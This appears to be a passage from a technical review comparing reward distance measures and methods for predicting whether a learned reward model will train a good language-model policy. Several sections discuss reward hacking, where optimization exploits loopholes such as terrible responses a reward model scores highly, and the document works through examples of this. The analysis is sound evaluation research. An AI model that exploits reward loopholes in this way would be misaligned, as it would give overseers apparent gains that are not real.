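$$R(s,a,s') - \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,A,S_2)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(s',A,S_1) - R(S_3,A,S_4)\right]$$

where S₁ stands for the states that follow s′ in the sample, S₂ for those that follow s, S₃ for all the states where a recorded transition starts, and S₄ for the states that follow them. Because these groups differ, shaping leaves a residue:

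$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^2\Phi(S_1) - \gamma\Phi(S_2) + \gamma\Phi(S_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(S_4)\right]$$

SRRD removes it with four more terms:

$$\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(S_1,A,S_5) - R(S_4,A,S_5)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(S_3,A,S_6) - R(S_2,A,S_6)\right]$$

S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂. Shaping subtracts the potential of the state where a transition starts, so γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) cancels γ²Φ(S₁). The same term also adds the potential of S₅, which the term starting from S₄ cancels. The other two terms work the same way, with S₆ in place of S₅.

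The terms for transitions from S₄ to S₅ and from S₃ to S₆ pair states that need not follow each other, so many of those transitions will be missing. Some will usually be present, because S₄ contains S₁ and S₃ contains the non-final states of S₂.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the residual shaping relative to the size of the canonical reward. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that the sample includes almost all transitions from each state to the states that actually follow it. Part of SRRD's advantage may come from its formula having twice as many terms as the others, since the measure of size grows with the number of terms.

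Experiments on a 20-by-20 grid and a version of the bouncing-balls task compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped copy, whose distance from the original should be zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did barely better than a Pearson distance with no canonicalization. This test can't detect when a distance is too small, though, because a formula that always returned zero would get a perfect result.

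Another experiment tested whether the distances could identify the agent whose behaviour a reward was computed from. The researchers matched each reward to an agent using the most similar rewards with known agents. Over seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24. The gains were clearest for hand-written rewards. In StarCraft II, for example, SRRD's accuracy on these was 76.5%, compared with 67.4% for EPIC. On the hospital records, no method exceeded 64%. The experiment didn't test whether the distances predict if a reward will train a good policy, which is a different problem from recognizing an agent.

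Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons, objecting that it requires *policy evaluation* (calculating the value function V^π), which can take about as much computation as the policy training that reward distances are meant to avoid. The objection is partly right, since every new reward needs its own value function, and the Reacher estimates show that an approximate one may not be good enough. But evaluating a fixed random policy involves no exploration or search, so it avoids the failures that make training an unreliable test. A tester can also record the policy's behaviour once and score the recordings with each reward. SRRD can itself require a lot of computation. With 1,000 transitions and 1,000 sampled state-action pairs, it needs about a billion reward evaluations in the worst case, compared with about a million for EPIC.

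### Which dynamics to use

Skalse and colleagues recommend computing reward distances with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will work. Value-adjusted levelling needs only sampled transitions from that environment, which a tester can collect by running a random policy there.

The old environment's dynamics are a poor substitute for the new one's. On the slippery path, the two rewards have a STARC distance of zero as long as the path leads to B half the time, but they conflict once it always leads to C. STARC discards exactly the differences that were harmless under the old dynamics, and these can matter when the dynamics change. DARD carries a similar risk because its averages stay close to the reward's training data, which helps only while the same transitions remain possible. If the new environment has a door where there used to be a wall, the learned reward may well give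 arbitrary scores for going through it, and a distance that reflects those scores indicates a real problem.

Often the tester knows the new dynamics only roughly. Suppose the path leads to B with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the robot can instead stay put for a reward of 0.5. Under the first reward the path is always worth 1, so the robot should take it. Under the second it is worth twice the probability of reaching B, so the robot should take it only if that probability exceeds 0.25. If this is the robot's only decision, the STARC distance is 0 above 0.25 and 2 below it. A tester who tried only the middle of the range, 0.5, would therefore find no difference between the rewards. It is safer to compute the distance for several plausible dynamics, including the extremes, and report the largest.

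The results also show what to find out next. Here the tester could measure how often the path leads to B or ask the owner to compare B with C. Demonstrations from more than one environment can also help. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which combining environments made the learned reward less ambiguous.

EPIC is still useful when the dynamics are entirely unknown because its bound holds for any dynamics, though only relative to the size of the reward. If EPIC gives a large distance for a learned reward, the tester should check whether that distance comes from transitions that no plausible environment would allow.

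| Distance | What the tester needs | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | reward values for any pair of states, even impossible jumps | an upper bound on regret under any dynamics, relative to the size of the reward | arbitrary scores on impossible jumps |
| DARD | a dynamics model that holds in the new environment | no proven bound on regret | noise where neighbouring transitions have similar rewards |
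| STARC, with value-adjusted levelling | samples of the new dynamics and a value function for each reward | upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret under those dynamics, relative to the range of returns | estimates that are too high in large environments |
| SRRD | a sample of scored transitions | an upper bound on regret | little evidence on whether it predicts the results of training |

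## How well the checks predict the result of optimization

In the maze experiments, EPIC separated the rewards that trained good policies from those that didn't. Developers of language models rarely have a reference reward, so they usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs of responses. Researchers have tested this practice by training policies on many reward models and comparing the results.

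Accuracy is an average over ordinary responses, but optimization selects the responses with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly, except that it gives its highest score to a terrible kind of response that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts. A random pair includes such a response about 0.2% of the time, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99.8%. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 responses selects a terrible one 1.6% of the time, and keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning may train the policy to write only terrible responses.

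### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the learned reward's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

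$$\text{share} = \frac{J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average true score, π₀ is the starting model, π̂ is the policy optimized for the learned reward, and π\* is the policy optimized in the same way for the true reward. If π₀, π̂ and π\* have average true scores of 2, 5 and 6, the share is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 75%.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper's Kendall's tau values imply that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Reward models with nearly equal accuracy still led to quite different policies.

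Reward models used in practice may be harder to compare than these ten, which differed only in how noisy their labels were. Label noise probably makes a reward model worse on most kinds of response. All ten were also built from the language model they were then used to train.

The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy was most informative for PPO when the better response ranked near the top and the worse one in the middle, and for best-of-n when the pair had a middling response and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimizes more aggressively, so errors among the best responses matter more. A tester who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore include pairs of good and excellent responses, even though people find them harder to judge. Calibration error barely predicted the result, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

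Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy would imply in the simplest case, where the score is the true quality plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. If d is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, a response that scores s points above average is on average only d·s points better. Accuracy depends on the same number:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

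One model treats the learned reward's errors as simple noise. In this model, half of any apparent improvement is real at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths is real at 90%. More optimization always helps, though by less than the apparent improvement. Some of the 90 combinations behaved this way under best-of-n. In others with similar accuracy, the true score fell as n grew, so their errors can't have been the kind of noise the model assumes.

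### Matched and mismatched reward models

Malik and colleagues ran a similar test with real benchmark scores. They used PPO to train an open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 of their own reward models, and measured the results on nine tasks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on those tasks. A reward model counts as matched here if it was built from a Tulu model and its training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO.

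| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Eight of the nine matched reward models, all but the lowest-scoring, scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with these eight scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight. The benchmark did identify the bad reward models, which Malik and colleagues had trained on reversed preferences.

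The reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores, yet the top-scoring one improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Weakening the KL penalty did not solve this problem, and these models ranked just as highly on other reward benchmarks. Malik and colleagues recommend training a reward model from one's own language model, using the same method as a top-scoring reward model, instead of using the top-scoring model itself.

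The Llama-based models picked the best of the starting model's responses in the best-of-16 test, so inaccurate scoring of those responses is unlikely to explain their failure. Their scores may have been inaccurate for responses that appeared only later in training, or may have been a poor training signal for some other reason.

The narrow range among matched models could hide runs in which the policy improved and then collapsed, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found for each run. Developers can choose a checkpoint this way only if they can measure true performance during training, which they often can't do in a new environment.

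### Rewards that barely separate responses

An accurate reward model can also be a poor training signal because it gives almost the same score to everything the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the current policy's responses to one prompt. Accuracy doesn't measure this spread because it depends only on the order of the scores.

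Suppose a policy gives each of three responses with a probability of one third.

| Response | True quality | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Reward 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, while Reward 2 gets one wrong. But the variance is 0.00007 under Reward 1 and 0.127 under Reward 2. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each step changes a response's logit (the number that the network converts into a probability) in proportion to

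$$p \times (\text{score} - \text{average score})$$

where p is the response's current probability. With a step size of 1, one step raises the policy's average true quality from 0.367 to 0.368 under Reward 1 and to 0.421 under Reward 2, a gain about 50 times as large.

Multiplying Reward 1's scores by 50 would solve the problem for this prompt, but if the reward model separates responses widely on other prompts, those prompts would then dominate training. GRPO, another common algorithm, divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would remove most of the difference in this example. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold in their experiments with GRPO.

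The training time needed for a given improvement has a proven lower limit, which grows in proportion to V^(−1/3) as the average reward variance V shrinks. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the limit ten times higher. Another proof shows that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, because a reward that separates one model's responses may give nearly equal scores to another's.

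To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each of six reward models and used a seventh, ArmoRM, as the true reward. One of the six was ArmoRM itself with its scores squeezed together, which made it perfectly accurate but gave it a low variance. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the rank correlation with the true improvement was 0.71 for variance, 0.20 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.54 for accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.83. The experiment shows that accuracy can be a misleading predictor, but it used only six reward models, one of them built to demonstrate this, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

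Variance mainly predicts the speed of training, not its final result. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards than under ArmoRM, and could then fall. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. To measure variance without labels, a tester can put the reward models on a common scale and score about ten responses per prompt from the starting model. Very low variance is a warning sign, but high variance may come from noise or a loophole in the reward.

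Razin and colleagues found that reward models that did well on other models' responses but badly on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, however, got no consistent benefit from testing on responses from the model they were going to train. The results may differ because the two groups made their reward models differently. Razin and colleagues trained theirs on different mixtures of responses, so each was better on some kinds than on others. Wen and colleagues used reversed labels, which probably hurt accuracy on all kinds. When a tester doesn't know where a reward model is weak, it is still safer to test it on the policy's own responses.

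### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better response, and they can pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user describes a presentation that went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and the other is clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its reason is that the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on this reward could learn to write bullet points.

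Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for labelled pairs, using human reviewers' comments where a dataset had them. Gemini then checked whether each reward model's reasons matched. Their *fidelity score* is the share of pairs where the reward model gets both the verdict and the reasons right. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were about equally accurate (74.1% and 74.7%), but their fidelity scores were 44.5% and 30.6%. When they trained the same policy with each reward model, the learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B eventually got much worse on them.

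Over all the reward models they used for training, the correlation with the policy's final performance was much higher for fidelity than for accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 |

The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, one of what appear to be only seven reward models in the comparison. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but by a modest margin. Lai and colleagues had also trained two of the seven models specifically to give matching reasons.

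The check can't be used on an ordinary reward model that outputs only a score. If the model also gives reasons, a tester in a new environment could ask the people who label pairs to write a sentence explaining each preference. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference may have several valid reasons, so some mismatches between the labelers' reasons and the model's will be false alarms.

### Accurate judges as training signals for creative writing

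In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also found that a more accurate judge can be worse to train on. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that only give a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used both kinds of judge to train policies to write stories, and rated the stories with a larger judge that served as the true reward.

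In seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the less accurate, answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead over all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two thirds of direct comparisons. The interval for the lead excluded zero in five of the eight. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

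Within a single training run of a reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. A developer who saved only the most accurate checkpoint would have discarded the one that trained the better policy.

The main result is harder to interpret because the judge used as the true reward may share preferences with the answer-only judges. It was also an answer-only model, and it supplied the labels for training the smaller judges. When a different model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated policy's stories had the same opening line, so a high rating did not mean varied writing. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in results.

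### Predicting the trained policy with PoEM

If developers have already trained policies on other rewards, they may be able to predict what a new reward would produce. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from a known formula. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for reward r is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

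If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + …, the exponential splits into a product, and the best new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

where π_k is the policy trained on reward r_k. Suppose the starting model gives response A half the time and response B otherwise. Training for brevity raises A to 80%, and training for politeness lowers it to 30%. For a new reward that is half of each, the formula predicts that A will have a probability of 57%.

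To apply this to a new reward, Hamidieh and colleagues take these steps:

1. Score a few hundred to a few thousand stored responses with the new reward and subtract the average for each prompt.
2. Compute log(π_k/π_ref) for each response under every old policy, and subtract the prompt averages here as well.
3. Use regression to find the weights with which these numbers best predict the new scores.
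4. Test the regression on prompts it has not seen. The share of variance it explains there is the *coverage*.
5. Combine the old policies with these weights to generate text, one token at a time.

The tester can then read what the combined policy writes without training anything on the new reward. The formula assumes that every old policy started from the same model, used the same KL penalty and reached its optimum. Generating token by token is a further approximation. Real training methods can also rescale rewards, so the prediction sometimes needs a correction for how far the policy will move.

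The predictions were good for combinations of rewards the old policies had been trained on. For mixtures of correctness and length in maths, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and the predicted length was within 15 tokens. The best single old policy could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. For combinations of learned reward models, the predicted policy achieved between 78% and 108% of the trained policy's gain in reward. On nine combinations of simple programmed rewards, PoEM's typical error in reward was about as large as the difference caused by repeating the training with a different random seed.

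The result of optimization was harder to predict for rewards outside the old set. Hamidieh and colleagues held out each of 50 policies in turn and predicted it from the others. They counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half the gain in reward and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. But a coverage threshold from one set of policies can't be reused for another, because in one set the predictions achieved more than half of the gain even though coverage was near zero. The experiments also used small language models, most with 0.6 billion parameters.

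Loopholes are a more serious problem for this use. Suppose β is 0.1, and one response in 10,000 from the combined policy exploits a loophole that raises its score by 1 above what the regression predicts. Optimal training would multiply the odds of such a response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so these responses would make up 69% of the output. A sample of 1,600 responses has an 85% chance of containing none of them, in which case the coverage doesn't change. Hamidieh and colleagues point out this weakness but have not tested whether PoEM predicts rare failures. PoEM is therefore better suited to previewing how a reward trades off known behaviours, such as accuracy and length, than to finding new ways to exploit the reward.

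### Best-of-n selection as a mild probe

Best-of-n selection does look for exploits, though not very hard. The KL divergence between its output and the starting model is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. A policy that gives only responses of a kind the starting model produces once in a thousand attempts has a divergence of at least 6.9. The earlier bound on how much a search overstates quality also grows slowly, but it assumes that large errors are rare.

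Best-of-n finds loopholes much more efficiently than reading random responses does. In the earlier example, the reward model gives its top score to one terrible response in a thousand. A tester who reads 200 random responses has an 18% chance of seeing even one of these. If the tester instead draws 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and reads the highest-scoring response to each, about 12 of the 200 will be terrible.

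The tester can use the same 64 responses to see how quality changes as optimization increases. For each prompt, the tester picks the highest-scoring response from the first 1, 4, 16 and 64, and people rate the four picks without seeing their scores. If the ratings fall as the tester picks from more responses, the reward fails even under mild optimization.

Reinforcement learning may still fail even if the ratings rise. RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 performance well, with a correlation of 0.87 over the 113 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested. One reason is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the model's variance. But a developer who chose a reward model for PPO by its best-of-16 result would have picked one of the Llama-based models, which did worse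 in PPO than all nine matched models. Among those nine, best-of-16 performance also had almost no correlation with the PPO result (about −0.1).

### Evidence from new domains

Nearly all of these language model results come from the domain in which the researchers trained or tested the reward. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and optimized policies on the same prompts. Razin and colleagues split one dataset between reward training and policy training, and Raychev and colleagues used stories throughout. Reward Auditor's risk scores correlated strongly with win rates after training, but that training also used prompts from the audit.

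The last row of the PPO table is the closest thing to a test in a new domain. It covers two reward models built from the same Tulu model as the policy, but trained on data that did not include the kind of prompts used in PPO. They raised the policy's score by 2.9 and 4.4 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the matched models. Their benchmark scores did not predict this shortfall, since most of the matched models scored lower on the benchmark. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because there are only two such models.

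Wen and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing accuracy on one type of prompt with the result of optimization on another. Accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n result on maths, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on code prompts. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy on maths and the result on maths was only 0.15. Accuracy also predicted the PPO result steadily less well as they rewrote a larger share of the test prompts. These reward models were not used in a new domain, but the results suggest that accuracy in the old domain will poorly predict the result of training in the new one.

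Hamidieh and colleagues kept the training prompts fixed within each set of policies and left new prompts to future work. The maze with the moved wall is a more direct test, but it is a small simulated task with a known true reward. None of the studies described here has run a comparable experiment for language models, which would involve taking a varied set of reward models from one domain, running the checks on prompts from a second, training policies in that second domain, and having people judge the results.
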